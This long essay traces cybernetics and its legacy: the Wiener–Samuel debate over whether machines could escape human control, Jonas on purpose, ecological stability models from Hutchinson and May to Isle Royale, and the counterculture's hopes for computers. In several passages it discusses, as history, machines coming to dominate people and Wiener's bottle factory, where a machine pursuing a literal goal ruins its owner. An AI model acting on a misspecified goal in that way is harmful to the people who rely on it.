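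Wiener's comparison with slavery is less convincing. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could be completely both. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves had ended up directing their Roman owners. He wrote that as machines became more capable, they came closer to the dominance over people that the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the nineteenth century. But a slave has interests that conflict with his master's, and the bottle factory has no interests. A narrower problem does carry over to machines, since an assistant that follows an order to the letter cannot make up for a mistake in it, while one that uses its own judgement may depart from a correct order.

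### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered in the same journal, *Science*, in September 1960. In extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces nothing that people have not put into it. Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

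Samuel was right that the draughts program had no mysterious will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on one. Wiener wrote in a 1952 paper that the danger lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not in a machine's independent will. Samuel quoted this passage many years later. Still, Wiener's talk of slaves and of machines taking over made him easier to misread.

Wiener and Samuel's underlying disagreement was about whether programmers can foresee what follows from their instructions. The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, but a person can write down the rules without knowing those moves. The subsidiary intentions Samuel described can also cause the harm. In the bottle factory example, the factory's program derives "make more bottles" from "maximise productivity" in the way he described, and the owner is ruined as a result.

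Samuel's later explanation of his program's success supports Wiener's point about speed. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports Samuel's view that the machine won through memory, accuracy and speed, doing in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. A machine that fast can act before people have time to criticize it, even without any knowledge that they lack.

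Samuel also expected programs that would change their own rules and design more powerful machines. He thought people would remain superior to machines because they would first have to understand how to instruct a machine to do these things, and because teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine will have. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but thought it about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

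Burck also cited an estimate by others that copying the brain would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. At those prices, his own figures of 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each give roughly 10.5 billion dollars, about a hundred million times less. Nobody needed to copy the brain to build today's large language models, which are neural networks that resemble it only loosely. They also show that Samuel was wrong that people must understand an ability before they can build it into a machine. Developers write the training procedure, but training sets billions of connections from examples, and the developers understand only part of the result.

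In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much good. He also noted that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was not yet fully realised. The good record of machines that people could still supervise was therefore weak evidence about machines beyond human supervision.

People who want power can also use a machine that has no will of its own. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener discussed a French friar's idea of a machine that would govern whole societies. He feared that a small group would use it to control everyone else, rather than that the machine itself would seize control of humanity.

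### A target without a concern

In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, the philosopher Hans Jonas accepted that feedback devices reach targets but denied that the targets are their own. He distinguished having a purpose from carrying one out. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had classed a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful, but Jonas replied that only the people who fire it want to sink a ship, and that a miss is no failure for the torpedo itself.

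Jonas thought that an animal, besides sensing and moving, needed a concern that makes it go after some things and flee from others. He traced this concern to metabolism. A machine that is switched off still exists the next day, but an animal has to keep taking in food and renewing its body to stay in existence. He similarly objected that the cybernetic picture of society as a network for exchanging information does not explain why anyone should want the information. This objection is fair to the general theory but less fair to Wiener's own chapter on society, which describes many people who want money, power or the goodwill of their neighbours.

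Jonas's case for concern rested partly on inner experience, since we know from our own lives what it is to want something. The best reply keeps his distinction without relying on this evidence, and Sachs (2022) recommends basing purpose on how living things are organised. A heart pumps the blood that feeds the body's cells, including its own, so it helps maintain the body that maintains it. This gives pumping a purpose for the animal, whether or not the animal feels anything. A thermostat has no such purpose, because keeping a room at 20 degrees does not maintain the thermostat.

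On this reply, Jonas is right that torpedoes and thermostats have no purpose of their own. But unlike an argument from feeling, the reply leaves open whether an engineer could build a machine that does have one because it repairs and maintains itself. Sachs adds that whether this account fully explains purpose in natural terms depends on what we mean by "purpose" and by "natural" explanation.

Samuel found it reassuring that machines have no will, but the psychologist Ulric Neisser thought their lack of human motives was a reason for caution. As Burck reported, Neisser argued that if machines thought as people do, we would have no more reason to fear them than to fear people. Machines' shallow motivation does no harm in a technical problem with a simple test of success. But in moral, military or political decisions, people want many things at once, and they expect the decision-maker to do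 the right thing even in circumstances nobody foresaw.

Burck thought that competition would protect business from this danger, because a company that left its judgement to a computer would lose to smarter rivals. This again relies on the market as a regulator, and although competition may well ruin the owner of the bottle factory, it would do so only after he had filled his warehouses.

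## How ecologists modelled nature as a self-regulating system, and why many stopped

Long before cybernetics, people believed in a balance of nature, in which a disturbed population or landscape returns to its former state by itself. In the fifth century BCE, Herodotus supposed that predators had not eaten all the hares because providence had made hares breed quickly and lionesses bear only one cub in a lifetime. He offered no mechanism apart from good design. In the 1940s, ecologists found a mechanism in negative feedback, and over the next thirty years many described forests, lakes and grasslands as systems that regulate themselves.

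### Nature as a circuit

Ecologists took the idea of self-regulation directly from cybernetics. G. Evelyn Hutchinson, a zoologist at Yale, attended the Macy conferences, and in 1948 he published "Circular Causal Systems in Ecology", whose title echoes that of the conferences. He described chemical loops that steady the atmosphere, in which oceans and plants take up more carbon dioxide when the air contains more of it, and loops that limit a population, in which crowding slows its growth.

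Crowding often takes effect late, for example because a pasture needs time to grow back after too many animals have grazed it. Hutchinson wrote this as

dN/dt = rN(t) [1 − N(t − τ)/K]

Here *N* is the size of the population, *K* the number its surroundings can support, *r* its growth rate when it is small, and *τ* the delay. The population settles at *K* only if *rτ* is below π/2 (about 1.57). At *rτ* = 2, it oscillates indefinitely, with peaks about 40 times as high as its troughs. Hutchinson's own equation therefore gave no general reason to expect a balance.

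Appalachian State University's *The History of the Ecosystem Concept* counts Hutchinson among the first ecologists to use "black boxes", which record what enters and leaves a system without describing what happens inside. His student Howard Odum applied this accounting to energy. In the 1950s, Odum studied Silver Springs, a spring in Florida, where plants captured 20,810 kilocalories per square metre per year, herbivores took in 3,368, carnivores 383 and top carnivores 21. He later represented ecosystems as electrical circuits, in which a battery stood for the sun and the current for food moving along the food chain.

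His brother Eugene made the ecosystem the basic unit of a leading textbook, *Fundamentals of Ecology* (1953). He called the stability of ecosystems homeostasis, and later homeorhesis, which means returning to a path of development rather than to a fixed state. He also thought that ecosystems become more harmonious as they mature, with their organisms cooperating more closely and protecting the ecosystem better from disturbance.

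A circuit diagram cannot support that claim, because energy can flow steadily through a system that regulates nothing. Silver Springs was steady largely because an underground reservoir supplied it with water of nearly constant temperature and chemistry. Pasquinelli (2017), in *The Automaton of the Anthropocene*, points out that ecology and cybernetics shared the idea of equilibrium, but ecologists located self-regulation in the flow of energy and cyberneticists in the flow of information. *Systems Ecology Reloaded* adds that Howard Odum failed to show that ecosystems have natural boundaries, and that he treated them as physical and chemical systems rather than biological ones.

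### The attempt to model a whole grassland

The largest test of this approach was the grassland programme of the US International Biological Program, which ran from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s. George Van Dyne of Colorado State University directed it. At the Pawnee site in north-eastern Colorado and other grasslands, researchers measured weather, soil water, plants, insects, mammals and the organisms that break down dead matter. They wanted a computer model of the whole system that could predict the effects of grazing, irrigation or fertiliser.

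This kind of model divides the grassland into compartments, such as live roots or grasshoppers, and calculates how much matter or energy moves between them at each step. With 100 compartments, there are 9,900 possible direct effects of one compartment on another. Even if only one in twenty exists, researchers must estimate about 500 relationships, many of which change with temperature and rainfall. An error in one estimate spreads through the model as the simulation runs.

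The programme produced working simulations, but not the general predictive model its planners wanted. Its more lasting results were measurements, especially of life below ground, and a generation of ecologists who could build models. Some of these ecologists later built narrower, more successful models, such as CENTURY, which simulates carbon and nutrients in soil. The programme left open whether grasslands regulate themselves, because even a well-funded team could not measure a grassland closely enough to find out by simulating all of it.

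### Why more connections can mean less stability

Many ecologists of the 1950s thought that nature's complexity kept it stable. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* recounts that Robert MacArthur took from Odum the argument that an ecosystem becomes more stable as energy has more paths up the food web. If one prey species becomes rare, its predator can eat another. In 1955, MacArthur proposed measuring this stability with the formula for entropy. A predator that eats only one species scores 0 bits, and one that eats four species in equal amounts scores 2 bits.

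Ashby, who had built the homeostat, helped undermine this belief. In 1970, he and Mark Gardner simulated randomly connected systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables. The systems were usually stable up to a certain density of connections, above which stability quickly became rare. Two years later Robert May, an Australian physicist who had turned to ecology, worked out where this change happens in large systems.

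May imagined *S* species at an equilibrium and disturbed their numbers slightly. If *xᵢ* is the deviation of species *i* from its equilibrium, then

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ xⱼ

The term −xᵢ is self-damping of strength 1, so each species would return to equilibrium if the others had no effect on it. Each *bᵢⱼ* is the effect of species *j* on species *i*. With probability *C*, the *connectance*, this effect is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, the interaction strength. Otherwise it is zero.

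Whether the disturbance grows depends on the system's *eigenvalues*, which give the rates at which particular patterns of deviation grow or shrink. They can be complex numbers, in which case the pattern also oscillates. A positive real part means growth. For large *S*, the eigenvalues of the random effects fill a disc around zero of radius σ√(SC), and self-damping moves the whole disc one unit to the left. It lies entirely on the negative side, so that every disturbance dies away, only if

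σ√(SC) < 1

The square root appears because each species receives about *SC* random pushes up and down, which partly cancel. At a connectance of 0.1, the limit on *σ* is 1/√10, or about 0.32, for 100 species and 1/√20, or about 0.22, for 200. A large random system is almost surely stable below the limit and almost surely unstable above it.

May also used Gardner and Ashby's simulations to show that the arrangement of the links matters. Twelve species with a connectance of 15 per cent had almost no chance of being stable. When the same number of links joined the species into three separate groups of four, the chance rose to 35 per cent. Ashby had similarly concluded that the parts of an adaptive machine need some independence from one another.

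The result depends on strong assumptions: the links are random, every species has the same self-damping, and the disturbance is small. The calculation also starts from an equilibrium in which every species survives, which a random set of species may not have. An unstable equilibrium does not imply extinction, because population sizes may start to cycle instead. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) therefore treats May's system as a null model, a baseline for finding out what makes real ecosystems different. May's result refuted the claim that complexity must bring stability, but it did not show that complex ecosystems are unstable.

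Real links come in pairs. Suppose two species each have self-damping of 1, and their effects on each other are *a* and *b*. The eigenvalues are

−1 ± √(ab)

If the predator gains (*a* = 2) and the prey loses (*b* = −2), the eigenvalues are −1 ± 2i, and after a disturbance the populations oscillate but settle back to equilibrium. If each species benefits the other (*a* = *b* = 2), one eigenvalue is +1 and the disturbance grows.

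In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) extended the analysis of this difference to large networks. The table gives the largest number of species at which at least half of their simulated networks were stable, with *C* = 0.1 and *σ* = 0.25.

| Type of network | Largest number of species |
|---|---|
| Predators and prey, randomly linked | 1,201 |
| Predators and prey, in a realistic food web | 461 |
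| All types of link at random, as in May's model | 168 |
| Competitors only | 62 |
| Mutual benefit only | 41 |

Predators and prey can therefore form much larger stable communities than May's limit allows, though a realistic food web (here from the "niche" model) is less stable than a random arrangement of the same kind of links. The last row is evidence against equating harmony with stability. A community in which all links are helpful is the hardest to keep stable, because mutual benefit is a positive feedback loop in which more bees mean more flowers and more flowers mean more bees. In nature the benefit levels off, because a flower needs only so many visits.

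In *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016) analysed 116 real food webs and found no relationship between stability and the number of species, the connectance or the interaction strength. This result fits neither the old belief nor May's random model. They then shuffled the data to remove one feature at a time. When they replaced the natural mix of many weak links and a few strong ones with a normal distribution, more complex webs were less stable, much as May had predicted.

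This seems to contradict Allesina and Tang, who calculated that many weak links make predator–prey networks less stable. Jacquet and colleagues think the effect they found may be due to the size of their webs, which had only 6 to 54 groups of species, whereas the theory describes very large ones. Their webs also came from models that assume the ecosystem is in equilibrium, and they had no data on self-damping. They can therefore compare the webs' relative stability, but cannot show that the ecosystems were in equilibrium.

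The answer also depends on what ecologists mean by stability. In *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied models of 217 marine food webs. Webs with more groups of species were less stable in May's sense. But they also tended to have sparser connections, and sparser webs lost less biomass in simulated die-offs and regained more of it within a year. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, Thorne (2026) uses stability tests from control engineering to extend May's question from random networks to structured ones.

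### Resilience and the spruce budworm

C. S. Holling, an ecologist at the University of British Columbia, thought ecologists were paying too much attention to equilibrium. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), he defined *stability* as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined *resilience* as how much disturbance a system can absorb while keeping the same relationships among its parts.

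Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat the needles of conifers in eastern Canada. Six outbreaks had occurred there since the early 1700s, and between them the insect was extremely rare. Birds, parasites and other enemies keep its numbers low until a run of dry years coincides with a forest full of mature balsam fir. The budworm then multiplies faster than its enemies can eat it and kills much of the fir, leaving spruce, birch and a dense growth of seedlings. Its numbers collapse when the food runs out. Between outbreaks, fir crowds the spruce and birch, and the outbreaks keep the fir from replacing them. Holling concluded that the forest was very unstable, and that this instability made it enormously resilient.

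In 1978 Holling and two colleagues described the budworm's escape with an equation, which in simplified units is

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/q) − x²/(1 + x²)

Here *x* is the density of budworms and *q* is the highest density the foliage can feed. The last term is the number of budworms that predators eat. It rises steeply once there are enough budworms to attract predators, then levels off because predators can eat only so much. As the trees grow, the same predators have more foliage to search, which in these units raises *r*.

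With *q* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the equation has a stable low density at 0.68, a threshold at 2 and a stable high density at 7.3. If a few dry years push the population from 0.68 to 1.9, predators bring it back down, but if they push it to 2.1, it rises to 7.3. At *r* = 0.55, the low density is 0.93 and the threshold is 1.40, so the gap between them has shrunk by nearly two-thirds while the number of budworms at the low density has risen by just over a third. Once *r* rises above about 0.56, the low stable density disappears and an outbreak follows. The outbreak ends only when *r* falls below about 0.38, so returning the forest to its state just before the outbreak is not enough.

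A variable can therefore look steady while a collapse becomes more likely. A manager who watches only the number of budworms, or the yearly catch of fish, may not notice that the threshold has moved. Lake Michigan's fishery caught around six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years, but by the 1950s the trout were almost extinct. The immediate cause was probably the sea lamprey, a parasite that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built. But Holling argued that decades of fishing had already made the trout vulnerable. Keeping the catch steady meant removing the fish that would have absorbed the shock, which left a younger population in which a slight rise in deaths could start a collapse.

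The trout evidence is only suggestive, because the lakes were also changing chemically and there was no unfished lake for comparison. Holling acknowledged that his cases were a biased sample and that some badly disturbed ecosystems had recovered fully. He found broader support in thirty years of Canadian records on forest insects. Populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely but withstood extreme weather better than the steadier populations in mild climates.

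He also cited an experiment by Carl Huffaker and colleagues with plant-eating mites and the mites that prey on them. When both could move freely through a small enclosure, their numbers swung more and more widely. When the experimenters put up barriers, the two species lasted longer together. Mites from one area could resettle another where their kind had died out, so both species could survive overall without steady numbers in each area.

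### Are ecosystems cybernetic?

In 1979 two physiologists, Joseph Engelberg and Louis Boyarsky, attacked the comparison between ecosystems and regulators. According to *La metáfora cibernética y los ecosistemas*, they reserved the word "cybernetic" for systems with information loops whose function is to regulate the whole. A thermostat qualifies because its small electrical signal controls a large flow of heat. They argued that an ecosystem has no such loops. When wolves eat moose, each species affects the other's numbers, but no signal carries information about the state of the forest to a part that corrects it.

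Several ecologists replied in 1981, including Bernard Patten and Eugene Odum, who defended the older view in *The Cybernetic Nature of Ecosystems*. Mathew's lecture slides, *The Cybernetic Nature & Stability of Ecosystems*, set out the same position. In this view, physical and chemical signals connect all the parts of an ecosystem and steer the whole, but the control is internal and diffuse, unlike in an engineered system, which has a separate controller with a specified target.

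Patten and Odum were right that regulation does not need a central controller. Many separate processes keep blood sugar within limits, and Ashby's four magnets settled without any one of them directing the rest. But the possibility of diffuse control is weak evidence for a balance of nature. A body's regulating processes evolved because animals that had them left more offspring. An ecosystem does not reproduce as a whole, so there is no similar reason to expect its feedback loops to protect it. A scent that leads a wasp to a caterpillar benefits the wasp and perhaps the plant that released it, but it may not benefit the forest. Engelberg and Boyarsky were therefore right to deny that feedback among species amounts to regulation of the ecosystem, even if their definition of "cybernetic" was narrow.

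### Wolves and moose on Isle Royale

The numbers of wolves and moose on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, have never settled for long, although it might be one of the likeliest places for an ecosystem to reach a balance. Wolves are the only predators of moose there, and nobody hunts either animal. Researchers have surveyed both every winter since 1958, except in 2021. In the early 1980s, a virus that probably arrived with a visitor's dog helped to reduce the wolves from 50 to 14 in two years. By the mid-2010s, inbreeding had left only two wolves, and the moose increased to about 2,000 in 2019.

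The US National Park Service brought 19 new wolves to the island in 2018 and 2019. Michigan Tech's *wolf population stabilizes moose decline slows* (2024) estimated that there were 30 wolves and 840 moose. The university's *Isle Royale Wolf Population Nears Historic High as Moose Numbers Plummet* (2026) reported 37 wolves, the most since the late 1970s, and 524 moose in the winter of 2026. Wolves had killed about 24 per cent of the moose in a year, and for the first time the researchers saw no calves during the count. The wolves were still increasing after the moose had fallen by more than half, which is the late correction that Hutchinson's equation describes.

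The vegetation has responded even more slowly. Moose browsed young balsam firs heavily from 2018 to 2021, and the trees have not recovered even though there are now far fewer moose. In the latest measurements, they had grown an average of 2.7 centimetres in a year, compared with about 20 centimetres when browsing is light.

Isle Royale is one small island with few species, so it cannot represent ecosystems in general. Its isolation also makes inbreeding more likely, because mainland wolves can rarely cross now that ice bridges seldom form. CBS News' *Isle Royale wolves inbred but likely to survive, study shows* (2026) reports that the relocated wolves also face inbreeding. Still, the island's record is evidence against the belief that predators and prey will find a lasting balance if people leave them alone, because the wolves would probably have died out without human intervention.

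### What replaced the balance of nature

Ecologists still accept that feedback limits many populations and that some ecosystems recover well from disturbance. Most no longer assume that an ecosystem has a single natural state that it will return to. They expect fires, storms, disease and newly arrived species to keep changing it, and they look for thresholds beyond which it may not recover. The ecologist Robert O'Neill quotes a 1992 statement by Steward Pickett and colleagues that the classical picture of closed, self-regulating systems "can no longer serve as an adequate foundation for conservation".

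Some people concluded that conservation was pointless. O'Neill describes a backlash whose arguments included that species go extinct all the time and that there is no environmental crisis. That conclusion does not follow, since damage matters more if nature may fail to repair it. But the backlash also included the fair question of how to restore an ecosystem without knowing what to restore it to. On Isle Royale, the Park Service had to decide whether it wanted wolves on the island, and it chose to bring them back partly because the moose were destroying the young trees.

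## How the counterculture imagined computers in harmony with nature

Around 1970, while ecologists were starting to doubt the balance of nature, many young Americans adopted it as a guide to living. Some wanted computers to be part of that balance. This was surprising, because they knew computers mainly as machines of the military and large corporations, and cybernetics had grown out of work on anti-aircraft guns. But the hope that people and computers might live as partners also came from military research.

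### A partnership like the fig and the wasp

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who studied hearing, learned cybernetics from its founders. According to Nemenyi's *What is an internet?* (2019), he joined Wiener's weekly discussion circles in the 1940s and took part in a Macy conference in 1950. He also worked on SAGE, an air-defence network whose computers suggested actions to military officers.

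In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) modeled the relationship between people and computers on the one between the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree needs the wasp to reproduce, and the wasp relies on the tree for food, with its larvae living and feeding inside the fig. Licklider hoped that people and computers would soon depend on each other as closely.

Licklider's reasons were practical. In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise, he spent hours converting the results to a common measure, then saw the answer in seconds. He admitted that one person was a tiny sample, but the finding suggested which work computers could take over. People would set the goals, propose hypotheses, judge the results and deal with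 very unlikely events. Computers would search records, draw graphs, run simulations and test the hypotheses against data. The exchange had to be fast, because a battle would be over before a commander received results that took a week to program and print.

Licklider contrasted this partnership with large control systems in which people did only the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. But he did not expect the partnership to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would do most of the thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily important thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He had compared the partnership to that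 of the fig and the wasp, which stay together because neither can do without the other. His forecast undermines the comparison, because computers would stop needing people once they could do both halves of the work.

In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, put Licklider in charge of an office that paid for much of the work behind interactive computing and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Nemenyi describes Licklider's project as "artificial homeostasis" applied to thought, using Wiener's term for devices such as automatic insulin dispensers. The influence of cybernetics on Licklider is well documented, but this description overstates it. In his 1960 paper, people and computers correct each other, but he names no variable that they hold steady.

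### The cybernetic meadow

The San Francisco poet Richard Brautigan spent part of January 1967 as poet in residence at the California Institute of Technology. That year he imagined computers among deer and pine trees in *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, and a small activist press gave away copies in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, later adapted the title for an optimistic essay.

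Each of the poem's three stanzas begins "I like to think", followed by an impatient aside in brackets, ending with "(it has to be!)" in the third. The scene widens from a meadow to a forest to a whole ecology, and the computers' role changes with it. In the meadow, mammals and computers live in "mutually programming harmony", so each influences the other. In the forest, deer stroll past the computers as if they were flowers, and neither does anything to the other. By the end, people have stopped working and rejoined the other animals, and the mutual influence of the first stanza has given way to one-way care, with machines watching over them all.

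Many readers have taken this as a sincere wish. Mortensen, in *Tools of Transformation*, uses the phrase "machines of loving grace" for the small, clean technologies that writers of the period championed, such as solar-heated domes. Roszak (2000), in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, thinks the poem perfectly captures a wish to combine the best of high technology with a return to tribal life, though he finds the wish naive.

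Others read the poem as satire, or even as a dystopia. People usually say "I like to think" about something they would prefer to be true, and the asides could be the speaker's attempts to suppress his own doubts. "Programming" is also an odd word for a computer's effect on a deer, and the animals live peacefully under constant supervision, as they might in a zoo.

The words support both readings, and a person can badly want something while suspecting that it is absurd. On either reading, somebody would have to decide what the machines watch for and what they do when a person or animal misbehaves, which the poem leaves out.

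### Spaceship Earth and the *Whole Earth Catalog*

The American designer Buckminster Fuller encouraged the counterculture to think of the planet as a vehicle. As Mortensen explains, Fuller's "Spaceship Earth" was a closed system with limited supplies and humanity as its pilot, much like the steersman who gave cybernetics its name. The writer Howard Rheingold recalls that Fuller also liked to talk about the small rudder that controls the larger one on a big ship, an example of how a slight effort in the right place can turn something enormous. These images fit cybernetics well, but Fuller had been designing houses and cars on similar principles since the 1920s, so the link is largely a resemblance.

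Fuller also patented and promoted the geodesic dome, which German engineers had built decades earlier. The US military used domes to shelter radar equipment, and communes then built them out of scrap, including the roofs of old cars. One resident wrote that living in a dome brought people into "closer harmony with natural structure" and that corners "constrict the mind". Domes leaked, and Lloyd Kahn, who had published popular manuals on building them, eventually gave up on domes and let his book go out of print.

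Stewart Brand drew more directly on cybernetics. *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy* (Turner, 2005) describes how he inherited 100,000 dollars in stock in 1968, while his friends were leaving San Francisco to live on the land, and decided to help them with a catalogue. The first *Whole Earth Catalog* listed 133 items under seven headings, beginning with "understanding whole systems". The items included Fuller's books, a one-man sawmill and a 4,900-dollar desktop calculator. Readers of the *Catalog* could also find Wiener's *Cybernetics* there. The *Catalog* reviewed products and explained where to get them, but didn't sell them itself, and later issues included readers' reviews and letters. Within four years, it had sold more than 1.5 million copies.

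In *II Cybernetic Frontiers* (1974), Brand wrote that the science of control has "little to do with machines" and mostly to do with life, "with maintaining circuit". By a circuit he meant any self-correcting loop, such as the one formed when a student's questions improve the teacher. He had spent three years looking for a connection between this thinking and religion, because he wanted an ethic of "what is right for life". His borrowing from cybernetics is documented, but he added a great deal to it, since nothing in Wiener's theory makes a loop sacred.

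The *Catalog* also promised readers great power. Its statement of purpose began, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." Brand's favourite thinker on cybernetics, Gregory Bateson, thought this desire for power was the problem.

### Bateson's case against conscious purpose

Bateson, an anthropologist, had joined Margaret Mead in pressing Wiener to apply cybernetics to society. In *Conscious Purpose versus Nature*, a lecture to a London congress on liberation, Bateson (1968) began his case with the limits of consciousness. A television screen shows a picture but not the workings that produce it. Extra circuits could display some of those workings, but nothing would display the extra circuits. For the same reason, a mind can be conscious of only a small part of what it does. Bateson thought purpose selects this part, because people notice what will help them get what they want.

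Bodies, societies and ecosystems depend on feedback loops. In a sentence that Brand quotes, Bateson wrote that consciousness sees only "such short arcs as human purpose may direct". When people act on the part of a loop they can see, the damage spreads through the rest of it. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory made this mistake when he gave his machines instructions about production but not about sales.

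Bateson's best example came from the South Downs, the chalk hills in southern England where he had collected beetles at the age of 12. Sheep and rabbits kept the turf about an inch high, and 30 or 40 species of plants grew in it. When cars came, the farmers removed the sheep because fencing the hills would have cost too much. The rabbits kept the grass short until a virus killed nearly all of them. The virus had reached England in 1953, a year after a French physician released it to clear the rabbits from his estate. When Bateson went back, the grass was three feet high and the turf had only about five species. Everyone involved had acted for a sensible reason, such as keeping sheep off the road or getting rid of pests, without considering the orchids and other plants in the turf.

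Bateson thought the same error could reinforce itself. An alcoholic who insists "I can beat the bottle" treats the bottle as an enemy separate from himself, and his pride leads him into another contest, which he loses. Bateson suspected that societies become addicted to pesticides and economic growth in a similar way. He also worried about "self-maximizing entities" such as companies, political parties and nations, which the law treats as persons. He called them collections of *parts* of persons, since they use only the part of each member that serves the organisation's purpose.

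Bateson's argument is strong as a warning about partial knowledge, but his account of health is weaker. He defined a pathology as whatever destroys a "climax", the rich and complex state that he thought an undisturbed ecosystem reaches. Ecologists were abandoning this idea as a general standard, and his own example does not fit it, because human purposes had helped to make the turf whose loss he regretted. Farmers had kept the sheep for meat, and people had brought the rabbits to England in the Middle Ages.

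Purposeful action can also repair such damage. The large blue butterfly died out in Britain in 1979, partly because its caterpillars live in the nests of an ant that needs short, warm turf, and grazing had declined. Ecologists worked this out, restored the grazing and reintroduced the butterfly. They succeeded by tracing more of the loop, as Bateson's theory recommends, but they still had a definite goal.

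Bateson was reluctant to recommend anything. When Brand asked him about control, he replied, "To want control is the pathology", and added that nobody ever gets it. He also said that asking what to do about the problem already cuts the whole into pieces. His rejection of control goes too far, since the World Health Organization eradicated smallpox in the 1970s by determinedly pursuing a single purpose. Bateson's theory is a reason to look for unseen consequences before acting and to keep watching afterwards, but not to give up control altogether.

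### Communes without rules

The communes tested a different part of the hope, that people would settle into harmony if nobody governed them. Historians estimate that Americans founded between 2,000 and 6,000 communes in the seven years after 1965, compared with about 600 in the previous two centuries. Turner distinguishes the "New Communalists", who wanted to change consciousness, from the New Left, who marched and organised to change the government. A co-founder of Drop City, a settlement of domes in Colorado, wrote that it had "no political structure" and that things worked out because "the cosmic forces mesh with people".

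The communes did not last long. The sociologist Hugh Gardner visited about thirty of them in 1970. When he returned in 1973, most had collapsed or were close to it, and Drop City disbanded that year. Open Source Ecology's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* collects passages from Turner's 2006 history of the movement that explain how this happened. Without formal rules, leadership came to depend on charisma. Some communes split into hostile factions, and others came under nearly dictatorial gurus. Members also fell back on the habits they grew up with, so women did most of the cooking, cleaning and childcare.

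Turner (2017) says in *Don't Be Evil* that many of these communes were among the most segregated and authoritarian places he has studied. They sometimes harmed their neighbours too. In the passages that Open Source Ecology reproduces, one speaker complains that each time a white hippie bought land from a Chicano, the seller ended up stuck in the city the hippie had escaped.

In control theory terms, many communes did settle into a steady state, ruled by whoever was most confident and by customs nobody had thought to question. Removing the formal rules also removed the usual ways to notice and correct this, such as a vote or a complaint to someone with the authority to act. The American feminist Jo Freeman had made a similar argument about women's groups in the early 1970s. She held that a group without a formal structure still has an informal one, which its members find harder to challenge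 because nobody admits it exists.

Gardner's account supports this explanation, since the few communes that lasted more than several years tended to have highly structured government and often a religion. But it does not prove that rules made them last, because a shared faith may both keep people together and make them willing to accept rules. The communes also ran out of money when gifts from family and friends stopped. The economy went into recession in 1973, and the withdrawal of American troops from Vietnam that year removed one reason for dropping out.

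Strong leadership caused other problems. Stephen Gaskin, a former university teacher, and about seventy followers founded The Farm in Tennessee in 1971, and by the late 1970s it had about 1,500 members. In 1983, deep in debt and tired of Gaskin's authority, the members voted to stop pooling all their resources and became a cooperative with dues. About 200 people still lived there in 2005.

These failures are evidence against leaderless harmony rather than against cybernetics. Most communards had probably never read Wiener, and Drop City was three years older than the *Whole Earth Catalog*. But Brand knew that the *Catalog* had encouraged people to try to live independently, and in 1974 he publicly regretted it. He called self-sufficiency "a damned lie" and gave a reason close to Bateson's, that living things always depend on one another and no self can be separated from the rest.

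### From the record shop to the hive

Some people who shared these hopes turned to computers, often with a more practical aim than Brautigan's. According to Roszak, a group of Berkeley programmers who came together in the protests of 1970 objected that governments and large corporations had nearly all the computing power. They acquired a retired mainframe from a financial company and set up Resource One, which they hoped activists would use for mailing lists and surveys. It had little success, but it led to Community Memory, which put free public terminals in places such as Leopold's Records in Berkeley. Anyone could type in a notice or search those others had left. The parent company named itself Loving Grace Cybernetics, after Brautigan's poem.

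In Community Memory, people wrote and answered the messages, and the computer only stored and sorted them. This was closer to Licklider's division of labour than to the last stanza of the poem, in which machines watch over people. Lee Felsenstein, one of the founders, thought industrial society might collapse, and wanted machines so simple that people could repair them with parts from the rubble.

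The *Catalog* also influenced professional researchers. Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, took the centre's librarian to Brand's shop, where they bought a copy of every book. In 1985 Brand and Larry Brilliant, a physician who had worked on the smallpox campaign in India, started the WELL, an early online discussion service. Turner found that its first managers were all veterans of The Farm. They wanted the WELL to govern itself, so they rarely intervened in quarrels and gave users a filter to hide messages from anyone they disliked. In its first six years, they expelled only three people and later let all three back.

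The WELL was a more successful experiment than the communes, but also an easier one. Its members didn't have to cook or raise children together, and they could log off if they were unhappy. Its owners could also remove people, though they hardly ever did. By 1992, about 70 of its roughly 6,600 members wrote half of the contributions, so the lack of a hierarchy did not give everyone an equal voice.

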